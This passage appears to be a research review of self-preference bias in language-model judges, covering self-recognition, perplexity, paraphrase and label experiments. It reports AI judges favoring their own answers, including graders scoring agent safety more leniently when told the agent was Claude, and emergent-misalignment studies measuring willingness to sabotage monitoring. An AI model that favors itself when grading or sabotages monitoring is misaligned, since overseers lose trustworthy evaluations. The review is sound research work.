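Models also hold much more information about authorship than their answers reveal. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, a simple classifier read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B without seeing the original prompt. Given one of the model's summaries and one by a person, it would pick out the model's about 99% of the time. Perplexity did no better than chance. By comparison, the slightly older Llama model that Ackerman and Panickssery questioned was right about 60% of the time on similar news summaries. The classifier had the advantage of training on labeled examples, though, and nothing shows that a judge uses the same information when it scores a text.

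### Steering a judge away from its own answers

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied steering to self-preference itself. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three outside models voted on which summary was better, and the judge's verdicts were sorted by those votes into harmful self-preference, justified self-preference, and cases where the judge and the panel both chose GPT-3.5's summary.

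They built vectors in two ways. The first took the difference between the average activations behind biased and unbiased verdicts, much as Ackerman and Panickssery had done for authorship. The second started with a vector and adjusted it step by step until the judge became more likely to give the panel's answer. They tried each method with the authors' identities hidden and with them labeled. For comparison, they fine-tuned the judge on the panel's choices.

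The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's verdict. An ideal method would reverse all the harmful verdicts and none of the others.

| Method | Harmful choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Agreed choices of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors labeled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
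| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted vector, authors labeled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The headline 97% is less impressive when read with the next column. The averaged vectors score close to the 100%, 100% and 0% that a judge would get by always choosing GPT-3.5's summary. They seem to have replaced a bias toward the judge's own text with a bias against it. The best of the adjusted vectors reversed about half of the verdicts that were already right. Fine-tuning fixed fewer harmful choices but did far less damage. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors are unstable and name position bias as a major confounder for the averaged ones.

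There is also some doubt about which choices were harmful. People who checked the panel's decisions agreed with 80% overall but only 44% of those that marked the judge's choice as harmful, so they sided with the judge in more than half of these cases. Roytburg and colleagues make a related point about their proxy control, arguing that better measurement should determine what a steering vector is trained to change.

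The vectors came from verdicts about quality, and no one asked the judge which summary it had written, so the experiment doesn't show whether recognition was involved. A more direct test would subtract the authorship direction while a judge compares two texts. If recognition causes harmful self-preference, the judge should choose its own answer less often when it is the worse of the two, and still choose it when it is better.

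### Training can erase recognition

Fine-tuning can also destroy self-recognition by accident. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code, risky financial advice or unpopular tastes in art. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment.

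The experiments used GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Seed-OSS 36B. After the harmful training, the models' ability to pick out their own news summaries fell to about chance in every case except Seed-OSS trained on unpopular tastes. Many of the models also gave inconsistent or false answers to "Who are you?" GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still named itself correctly even though its self-recognition fell, so the two abilities are evidently separate.

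General damage to the model may explain some drops in self-recognition, but not all. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen's self-recognition fell to near chance even though it got better at counting words.

The researchers then used 2,000 pairs of summaries to train the misaligned models to recognize their own summaries again. In GPT-4.1, this largely reversed the misalignment. Training on unpopular tastes had raised the average misalignment score from 0.03 to 0.49 across four tests, which included truthfulness and willingness to sabotage monitoring. Recognition training lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08, but so did training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions. In Qwen, recognition training was the least effective of the four. The reversal therefore does not seem to depend on recognition in particular.

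The evidence for self-recognition training is somewhat stronger when it comes before the harmful training. When GPT-4.1 first learned to recognize its own summaries, all four measures of misalignment were lower than they would otherwise have been. None of the other three kinds of training lowered all four. Training on the same summaries with random authorship labels made misalignment worse in Qwen and Seed-OSS.

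Training on a few thousand examples can increase a model's self-recognition, and training unrelated to authorship can eliminate it, so test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

Tagade and colleagues did not measure judging bias. If recognition drives self-preference, their misaligned models should favor their own text less, which would be easy to check. Their results are also a reason to interpret the 2024 fine-tuning experiment cautiously, because training a model to recognize its own summaries can change its honesty and willingness to sabotage monitoring. A rise in self-preference after such training could be another side effect.

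### Why a judge cannot check what it meant to write

People can often tell whether they said something by remembering whether they meant to. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some Claude models do something similar within a conversation. The experimenter showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced an unrelated reply, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident.

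The experimenter then repeated the test, but added a direction for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the direction after the forced reply had no such effect. The model must therefore have been comparing the reply with its internal state from before the reply. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most clearly, though the paper stresses that such abilities are unreliable.

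G. and Lindsey found a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. As a model reads, it stores information about each token and uses it to process later tokens. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer and asked the model whether anyone had done so, and it usually noticed. They then replaced the stored information about the user's question with information from a question that fit the planted words, and the model mostly stopped noticing. The swap worked even when the answer was already complete. It also worked through internal signals other than those that track surprise, so a model may have at least two ways to recognize its own text.

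A judge normally sees only the text of an answer, because the stored states from generating it do not carry over when someone pastes the answer into a new prompt. The judge can still check whether the wording is likely under its own predictions, or answer the question again and look for a match, but another model's answer could pass either test.

The exception is a model that reviews its answer in the same conversation. The original question and the text before it are unchanged, so the model still has the states that preceded the answer or can recompute them. A chatbot asked to check its last reply could therefore use this mechanism.

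## Does the judge respond to authorship, familiar wording or agreement?

A judge that favors predictable wording, or answers that match its own conclusions, will tend to favor its own text even if it doesn't recognize the text as its own. To separate these preferences from self-recognition, researchers have compared texts that are about equally predictable to the judge, and have reworded answers without changing their conclusions.

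### Familiar wording by any author

Wataoka and colleagues argue that judges favor text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it, and that judges favor their own text only because it usually has low perplexity.

They first measured the bias of eight judges, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Vicuna. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Each judge had written some of the answers.

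Their measure adapts a test of fairness known as equal opportunity, which checks whether a classifier identifies deserving cases equally often in two groups. Here, an answer is deserving if people preferred it, and the two groups are the judge's own answers and its rivals' answers:

Bias = P(judge chooses its own answer | people preferred that answer) − P(judge chooses the rival's answer | people preferred that answer).

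GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.52, followed by Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B. The other five judges scored fairly close to zero. Three of those five had negative scores, meaning they underrated their own answers.

This measure can make a strong model look biased when it isn't. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 88%, so a large share of the votes against it may be noise. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 95% of pairs, and people vote for the better answer 90% of the time. They would then vote for the rival in 14% of pairs, mostly by mistake. A judge that always chose the better answer would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes for its rivals, which would give it a bias score of 0.67.

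The researchers then measured each answer's perplexity, or how surprising it was to the judge given the question. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and, within each group, compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer. Four of the six open models favored the less surprising answer more strongly than people did. Several Llama models did too, although the data contained no human votes on those models' own answers.

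The most important comparison is between pairs that included the judge's own answer and pairs that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, most of the judges chose the less surprising answer about equally often in both groups. If authorship mattered in itself, a judge's own answers should have won more often than equally familiar answers by others. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that perplexity is the essence of the bias.

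That conclusion goes further than their data. They could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the most biased judge, so they inferred the explanation for its bias from other models. One of those, an open model called oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the theory badly. It favored low-perplexity text more than people did, and its own answers had lower perplexity on average than other models' answers, so it should have favored itself. Instead, its bias score was slightly negative. Perhaps its answers were so weak that their faults outweighed their familiarity.

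The researchers read examples of GPT-4's bias and found few clear factual errors in the answers. The answers differed more in approach, such as whether they stated a premise before answering. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may favor answers that follow its own policies, which is closer to agreement than to a preference for familiar wording.

### Is familiarity a rival to recognition?

A judge might recognize its own text because the wording is unsurprising to it. It would then mistake other familiar text for its own and favor that too, which would produce the pattern that Wataoka and colleagues found. As with verbosity, controlling for perplexity would remove the effect of recognition along with the confounder.

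This depends on whether judges use perplexity to recognize their own text, and the small Llama model that Ackerman and Panickssery tested did not seem to. In a model like that, controlling for perplexity would leave recognition largely intact. Some bias also remains after such a control. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at the outputs most familiar to the judges, the judges were still 1.48 times as lenient with their own failing code.

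"Familiar" can also mean more than one thing. G. and Lindsey told several models to write in the same character, such as a pirate, and then measured how uncertain each model was about the next word as it read the results. Each model was more certain when reading its own pirate text than other models', but it was most certain when reading text in its default assistant voice. They suggest that two factors contribute: how likely the model finds a text, which is all that perplexity measures, and how much of its training involved text of that kind.

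Perplexity can also reflect whether the judge agrees with an answer, not just how familiar the wording is. Wataoka and colleagues calculated it given the question, so a conclusion that the judge considers wrong raises the perplexity, though sometimes only slightly. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, so its perplexity is 2. If the one token that states the conclusion has a probability of 0.02 instead, the perplexity rises only to about 2.13. A judge can therefore disagree completely with an answer whose perplexity is ordinary.

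If judges favor their own texts because they recognize them, the bias should grow with length, since a longer text gives more clues to its author. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested this with 200 simulated medical consultations, cut to two, four, six or eight turns. The prompt told judges not to work out which model wrote what. They ranked their own model's consultations between 0.53 and 0.62 places higher than outside judges did, with no clear difference by length. This is weak evidence against recognition, because two turns may already contain enough clues.

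### Reading questions with known answers

Mahbub and Feng began with the recognition hypothesis and tried to reduce the bias by disguising the judge's answers.

The researchers used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles that average 4,200 words. Five models answered 2,086 questions: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each answer gave one of four options and a short explanation. The researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one model was right. Each judge read the passage, the question and both answers, and chose one answer. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

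DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its pairs, although that answer was right in only 66%. The weaker models chose their own answers less often than those answers were right. The three larger judges were much less accurate when their own answers were wrong. In those cases, DeepSeek-V3 was less accurate than both Llama 4 models, although it was more accurate than Llama 4 Scout overall.

For these harmful cases, the researchers also asked each judge, in a separate prompt, which of the two answers it had written. Across about 6,700 comparisons, the correlation between recognition and preference was 0.63. If judges picked their own answer half the time on both questions, this correlation would mean that they picked the same answer both times in about four out of five comparisons.

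The judge's own answer was wrong in all these cases, so the correlation can't be explained by judges claiming and preferring answers that really are better. But as with the code results of Pombal and colleagues, a judge may claim an answer as its own because it overrates that answer. Pooling the judges may also have inflated the correlation.

### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng took the idea for their first disguise from detectors of AI text. Some detectors change a few words and measure how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the text. A large drop suggests that the model wrote the text, because a model's own wording is already close to the wording it assigns the highest probability.

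Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, chose two words in the judge's explanation and replaced them with synonyms. It did not replace very common words or words that appeared in the question. After this change, the judges, especially the stronger ones, recognized their own answers less often. The judges were also less likely to choose their own wrong answers.

The researchers repeated the test with four more judges. The table shows how often each chose its own answer when that answer was wrong, and how often it correctly identified its own answers overall.

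| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer, original | After two synonyms | Recognized its answer, original | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Both measures fell for every judge, but not by much. Three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

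Mistral Small appears to have favored answers that it did not identify as its own, which is hard to reconcile with the recognition hypothesis. It identified its own answer only 8% of the time, yet it chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time. It also had the largest drop in bias and almost the smallest drop in recognition. However, position bias may have lowered its recognition score, and the model may encode information about authorship that does not appear in its output.

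Mahbub and Feng tested in three ways whether bias fell simply because the synonyms made the answers worse. First, they had each judge compare pairs of answers by two other models, before and after the same replacements. Every judge's verdicts changed much more when the altered answer was its own. Second, they used OpenAI's o3 as a stand-in for human readers, and it found little difference in quality. Third, 30 people compared the original and altered versions of 500 answers, with five people judging each, and showed no detectable preference.

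Together, these checks make damaged quality an unlikely explanation. They don't show that recognition is the cause, because a judge that prefers familiar wording would behave the same way. According to the reasoning behind the detectors, a synonym lowers the probability a model assigns to its own text more than the probability it assigns to another author's text. So the judge's own answer would lose more familiarity than another author's answer, even if the judge couldn't tell who wrote either.

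The replacements also affected verdicts that had been right. Counting these together with the verdicts that had been wrong, six of the nine judges became more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, 5.35%, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.8%.

### When the judge rewrites its rival's answer

If replacing two words with synonyms reduces self-preference, changing an answer's style more thoroughly should reduce it further. Mahbub and Feng therefore asked each judge to paraphrase its rival's answer while keeping the meaning. Both answers would then be in the judge's own style, so it could not use style to tell them apart.

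The bias got worse. Judges picked out their original answers more often than before, and more often chose them when they were wrong.

Mahbub and Feng explain this by what they call shared belief. A judge can pick out its own answer by style or by conclusion. When the styles match, it chooses the answer whose conclusion it agrees with, whether it is asked which answer is right or which one it wrote. Since the judge has now written the words of both answers, "recognizing" its own means little more than finding the one that reaches its original conclusion.

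Shared belief explains why a bias remained, but not why it grew. If style and agreement had both favored the judge's own answer, removing the difference in style should have weakened the bias. The rival's original wording probably helped the rival. For example, the rival may have argued persuasively for the right option, and the judge may have weakened that argument when paraphrasing it because it disagreed. The quality checks focused on the synonyms, so they don't rule this out.

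The result is also some evidence against the theory that judges favor low-perplexity text. A judge should find its own paraphrase of a rival's answer less surprising than the original, so if the theory is right, paraphrasing should have made the judge favor the rival's answer more. In this task, any such gain was too small to outweigh whatever favored the judge's own answer.

### Swapping the explanations

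The next experiment tested whether a judge favors its own style or its original answer. Suppose the judge wrongly chose option B and its rival correctly chose C. Mahbub and Feng had the rival write an explanation for B and the judge write one for C. When the judge compared the two, it could prefer the rival's explanation, which supported its original answer, or its own, which supported the answer it had rejected.

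The three stronger judges became more accurate because they more often chose the correct option when they had written the explanation for it. The two weaker judges became less accurate because the rival's explanation made them more likely to keep their original wrong answer. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models recognize their own writing better and prefer it, even when it contradicts their earlier choice. However, the stronger judges usually kept their earlier choice, so their judgment of which answer was correct usually affected the result more than the style of the explanation did.

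Differences in explanation quality alone could account for the difference between strong and weak judges. A strong model usually writes better explanations than its rivals. After the swap, its good explanation supports the correct option and a poorer one supports the wrong option, so any competent reader should choose the correct option more often. For a weak judge, the better explanation now supports the wrong option, so the same reader would do worse. The case for style would be much stronger if outside judges read the same swapped pairs and did not shift in the same way.

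### Restyled code

Mahbub and Feng also tested code, using programming problems from Chen, Wei and colleagues. The judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, compared their own failing solutions with working ones by six other models. A large Qwen coding model rewrote the judge's solution in a different programming style but left the comments unchanged. The researchers discarded the 2% of rewritten programs whose output had changed.

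The table shows half of the 12 combinations of judge and rival.

| Judge and rival | Chose its own failing code, original | Restyled | Recognized its code, original | Restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 45.5% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o | 61.0% | 50.0% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 2B | 85.7% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 | 74.3% | 64.7% | 42.9% | 32.4% |
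| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o | 62.8% | 62.8% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 55.6% |

Across all 12 combinations, the bias fell in eight and stayed the same in four, so restyling seems to help. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to weaker recognition, since average recognition also fell, but the two fell together in only five of the 12. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B became far less biased while its recognition hardly changed. Against GPT-4o, it rarely identified its own code but still preferred that code 61% of the time.

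The percentages suggest small samples, in some cases fewer than ten problems, so individual rows could easily be due to chance. The new style may also have made the bugs easier to see. Even so, the table gives little support to the idea that restyling works by preventing a judge from recognizing its own code.

### Can paraphrasing remove the bias?

Having the judge do the paraphrasing is clearly a bad idea, but an outside model can rewrite both answers in one style instead. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V3, and every judge they describe became less biased by their measure, though none became neutral. Rewriting the answers in a humorous style reduced excess preference from 8.4 to 5.9 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 2.0 to 1.2 for Qwen 2.5 72B. They suggest that some of the remaining bias may come from the content of the answers, which the rewriting left mostly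 intact.

Content can also reveal the author. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written an answer, with 97.1% accuracy. Shuffling the words made little difference, so vocabulary alone is a strong clue. But accuracy stayed above 90% even when another model rephrased or translated the text, which changes the vocabulary but keeps the meaning. The classifier also did well above chance on summaries of the answers. Models evidently differ in what they mention and in how much detail.

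Rewriting had a larger effect in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), which used a simpler classifier to identify which of eight models from different families had written a text. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Version of the answers | Correct author |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% |
| About a third of sentences paraphrased | 77.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 71.9% |
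| Fully paraphrased, with openings, endings, formatting, punctuation and capitals removed | 55.9% |

These classifiers learned from many labeled examples, and neither study asked a judge to choose between answers. A judge may be unable to use the traces that such classifiers can find. But a paraphrase that hides the author from a human reader may still leave evidence of who wrote the text.

Paraphrasing can also add signs of AI authorship. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, a separate model paraphrased both human and AI text. This made a method that identifies AI text from a model's internal activations less accurate, apparently because the paraphrased human text resembled AI writing. An evaluator who paraphrases text to hide authorship therefore has to consider whose style the paraphrase introduces, especially if the paraphrasing model is related to the judge.

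Rewriting can also change scores for reasons unrelated to authorship. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six models review 504 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, along with versions rewritten to sound either more confident or less confident. All six gave the less confident versions lower scores than the originals. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the more confident versions above the originals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them below, and the other two models showed no significant difference. No single style is neutral for every judge, so putting all answers into one style may replace one bias with another.

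Small changes such as synonyms avoid most of these problems but achieve less. Mahbub and Feng propose judging any disguise by how much more it shifts a judge's verdicts on its own answers than on other models' answers. They also recommend two measures that don't depend on disguise: excluding a model from judging its own output, and taking a majority vote among judges that give consistent verdicts.

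### Why a judge needs its own beliefs

No disguise can stop a judge from favoring its own answers because it agrees with them, since the judge relies on the same beliefs to identify correct answers. Suppose a judge and its rival disagree on 100 questions, exactly one of them is right each time, and the judge is right on 70. If the judge decides only by answering the questions again, and reaches the same conclusions, it will give 70 correct verdicts. It will also choose its own answer in all 30 cases where that answer is wrong, a harmful rate of 100%. If its beliefs had no influence and it had nothing else to go on, it would guess. Its harmful rate would fall to 50%, but it would give only 50 correct verdicts.

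Mahbub and Feng similarly conclude that eliminating self-preference completely would mean separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct. They therefore think researchers should aim to stop judges from relying too heavily on those beliefs.

Judges can fail to follow a reference answer even when instructed to use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) deliberately swapped the reference answers for different ones and told judges to assess answers against them. The judges often failed to do so when the reference conflicted with their own knowledge. They were not asked to assess their own text, so neither authorship nor a familiar style was needed to produce the error. However, the references were artificial, and ignoring a false reference is a less serious mistake than ignoring a correct one.

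Agreement on the conclusion does not fully explain the bias either. In the re-test by Roytburg and colleagues, some large judges still showed a bias on tests other than the QuALITY questions when the proxy answers reached the same wrong conclusion.

Training two models on the same data is one way to reduce their differences in style and belief together. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same collection of conversations. When the two then judged each other's answers against their own, their excess self-preference was 2.1 and 1.1 percentage points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that their developers had trained separately. The retrained models presumably both wrote more alike and judged by more similar standards, so we can't tell from the experiment which change reduced self-preference. Shared training also has a drawback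 as a remedy, because judges trained alike are more likely to make the same mistakes.

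## What happens when the judge is told who wrote the text?

Rewording an answer to change the clues to its author can also change its quality and familiarity. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing only the author label. If judges favor text because they recognize it as their own, labeling an answer as the judge's own should raise its score even when the label is false. Swapping the names in the 2024 study shifted GPT-4's choices on one of two sets of summaries, but those were real model names, so the models' reputations could also have affected the choices.

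### Judging choices instead of prose

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removes both the reputations and the writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it judged most useful for a single story, and repeated the task 30 times. The models wrote no stories, so the 300 selections show what each model chose but not how it writes. A simple classifier still identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

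The same ten models then rated every selection from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence, without being told who had made it. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the others, but the gap was significant for only three: Kimi K2.6 (1.09 points), GPT-5.5 (0.86) and Opus (0.51). Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model rated their own selections significantly lower than the others. Much of this reflects quality, since most judges also gave high scores to the selections by Kimi and GPT-5.5.

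After the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, judges rated their own selections 0.18 points higher on average. But two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything the same few scores. Such a judge can seem to favor itself just because it doesn't mark down its own weak selections. Without those two, the estimate was 0.003. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the bias differ between them, the average was still 0.18 but no longer statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.44.

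This is evidence against a bias that all the judges share. But the estimated bias varied a lot between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so some may favor their own selections while others mark them down.

The researchers also see the result as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, because a judge should find its own choices the most familiar. However, every selection used the same sentences, so the experiment can't test whether judges prefer familiar wording. Some models also didn't have consistent enough preferences to recognize. On average, two selections by GPT-5.5 shared about 11 of their 20 ingredients, while two by Mistral Large 3 shared fewer than three, close to the two that random picks would share.

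### "Your own selection"

In the second experiment, the researchers formed 40 pairs for each judge, using some selections more than once. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had scored the two almost equally. The judge then rated every selection twice, once with a prompt that called it "your own selection" and once with a prompt that attributed it to "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The table shows the average scores.

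| Label | Selections the judge made | Selections other models made |
|---|---|---|
| "Your own selection" | 4.92 | 4.91 |
| "Another language model" | 4.50 | 4.48 |

Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by about 0.43 points compared with labeling it as someone else's, regardless of who had actually made it. The effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how much the ingredients depended on one another. The true author made no measurable difference, partly because the researchers had chosen pairs with nearly equal scores.

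All ten judges scored text higher when it was labeled "your own" than when it was labeled "another language model". Compared with their unlabeled ratings, six of them raised scores for "your own" and lowered them for "another language model". Opus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "your own", GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "another language model", and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both labels. These changes from the unlabeled ratings are less certain than the gap between the labels, because the labeled prompts also said that the author had chosen the ingredients as the most useful for a story, which could have changed the scores by itself.

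The effect also appeared with full-length text. The ten models wrote research proposals, another model rewrote them all in one style, and the judges rated 85 matched pairs on a 10-point scale. The self label raised overall scores by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label therefore seems to change what a judge expects of a proposal, rather than simply adding points.

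The label "another language model" is explicit about AI authorship, while "your own" only implies it. Judges sometimes mark text down for having an AI author. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score AI-written texts out of 10. All three gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename credited a chatbot instead of a person, though the pattern was less consistent for documents Popov wrote himself. Part of the gap between the self and other labels could therefore be a penalty for AI authorship. A neutral label such as "another author" would help to separate this penalty from self-preference.

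### Telling a model who it is

A judge can interpret the label "your own" without being able to identify itself by name, but the label "GPT" marks a text as the judge's own only if the judge can identify itself as GPT.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that models often lack this knowledge. The main test is a word game in which the model reads 16 words, half good (such as "love" and "peace") and half bad (such as "hate" and "war"), and writes either its own name or a rival model's after each. Its score is the share of words for which it favors itself, by giving its own name to a good word or its rival's to a bad one. Random answers would score 50%. On the companies' public chat websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%.

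The preference vanished when the researchers used GPT-4o through its API, which lets developers run the model from their own programs. The website appears to give the model hidden instructions that begin by identifying it as ChatGPT, and the API does not. Without them, GPT-4o was easily confused about its identity, and when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it said Claude 2.0. They then added one line to the instructions to give each model its true identity or its rival's.

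| Model and rival | No identity given | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 52.7% | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 51.3% | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | – | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | – | 89.5% | 11.8% |

GPT-4o gave nearly all the positive words to whichever model it was told it was. Gemini did much the same, except that it split the words about evenly when told it was GPT. The models even favored "Kingo", a model the researchers had made up, when told they were Kingo.

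Telling GPT-4o "You are not ChatGPT" did not make it favor GPT, so seeing the name was not enough to cause the preference. The models also paired positive words with "me" more than with "them" when they had no assigned identity. This suggests that they associate "me" with good things, and that they favor a name once they take it to mean "me".

Telling the models to be neutral barely reduced the effect. Lehr and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models weren't just playing a role. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a model could play ChatGPT as instructed and still ignore a general request for neutrality.

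### How much does a word game say about judging?

On its own, the word game shows little about how a judge will treat text labeled as its own. The game has no right answers, and the prompt tells the model not to answer randomly, so the model needs some basis for choosing, and its own name is an obvious one. A judge comparing two answers can instead go by what they say. Lehr and colleagues also point out that associations don't always carry over into decisions. In the same word game, GPT-4o strongly links men with male-dominated jobs, but it does not systematically favor men when selecting people for them.

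They therefore also tested decisions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates who had praised one model and dismissed another, security software that ran on one of the models, and a medical chatbot for a hospital. When GPT-4o was told in its instructions that it was ChatGPT, it rated the safety of a GPT-powered chatbot at 4.77 out of 7 and a Gemini-powered one at 4.61. When it was told that it was Gemini, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12.

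The models significantly favored the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of the 24 comparisons, usually by less than a quarter of a point. Gemini was less consistent. Even when told its true identity, it did not rate Gemini-powered medical chatbots as safer than their rivals.

These decisions are closer to judging, but the models rated products and people connected with a name, not their own writing. The experiments show that a model's belief about who it is can change its ratings, but not that a judge reading two unlabeled answers has any belief about which one is its own.

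Anthropic ran an even closer test in its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Claude models graded how safely an AI agent had behaved, with a prompt that attributed the agent's work to either Claude or another company's model. A different small model had done all the work, so the graders had no writing of their own to recognize. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it was told the agent was Claude, especially when its instructions reminded it that it was Claude too. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10. The effect of the reminder fits the word-game results, since a name seems to matter more when the judge is reminded of its own identity.

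### Real names on medical answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges favored their own answers slightly less when they could see who wrote each answer, although they should favor them more if a label can raise scores this way.

The study measures bias by how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than the seven outside judges do on average. Ranks, unlike raw scores, don't depend on how generous a judge is in general. For example, scoring out of 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the outside judges did, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher.

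The eight judges ranked the same answers to 200 of the medical questions with and without the name of the model that wrote each answer. The average bias fell from 1.24 places to 1.15, so more than 90% of it remained. The drop of 0.09 is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15). The bias fell for seven of the eight judges, but only Claude Opus 5's drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

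Popov also found that names add little to self-preference. The judges scored 90 AI-written texts, some from their own model family and some from rival families. The first column of the table shows how much higher than expected each judge scored its own family's texts when the filename named no author. The second shows how much higher the judge scored those texts when the filename named its own family rather than a rival.

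| Judge | Extra points for its own family's text, no name | Extra points from its own family's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.55 | 0.16 |

Sol and Argon preferred their own families' texts when the author wasn't named, and this preference was several times larger than the effect of adding the name. Sonnet gave its own family's texts lower scores, and adding its family name made no clear difference to those scores.

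A small average effect can hide large effects on single documents. When Sonnet judged four documents that Popov had written himself, putting Claude's name in the filename instead of a rival's lowered its scores by 0.10 points on average. But it lowered the score for a book excerpt by 0.56 and raised the score for an exam answer by 0.75.

### Why didn't the names increase the bias?

The simplest explanation is that a judge may not recognize the name as its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* describes putting a name on each answer but does not mention telling the judges which model they were. GPT-4o could not identify itself through the API, and newer models that can identify their developer still have trouble naming their exact version. Such a judge would have no reason to treat "gpt-5.6-sol" differently from the other seven names. The words "Your own selection" refer to the judge without requiring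 it to recognize a name.

The judges might also have recognized their own answers from the text, in which case correct names would add no information. This would explain why the bias did not grow, but not why it shrank.

The drop may come from the outside judges, because the measure also depends on their rankings. Suppose a judge ranks its own answer second whether or not it sees the names. If the outside judges move that answer from fourth to third when they learn who wrote it, the measured bias falls from 2 to 1.

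Something similar could have happened with Opus. It already ranked its own answers first nearly every time, so it had almost no room to rank them higher once it saw the names. But its bias could easily fall if its name led other judges to rank its answers higher. The paper reports only the difference between Opus's ranking of its own answers and the other judges' ranking of them, so it is unclear which changed.

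The tasks also differ in how similar the options were. The self and other labels were attached to selections that the judge had already scored as nearly equal, and a label has the most influence when little else separates the options. The medical answers varied far more in quality, with average ranks from 1.9 to 7.0. The 2024 results fit this explanation, since swapping the names had little effect on the news summaries where GPT-4 already had a very strong preference.

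Finally, a judge that sees the names may avoid obvious favoritism. Developers now test for favoritism and may also train against it, but no one has shown that this explains the medical result.

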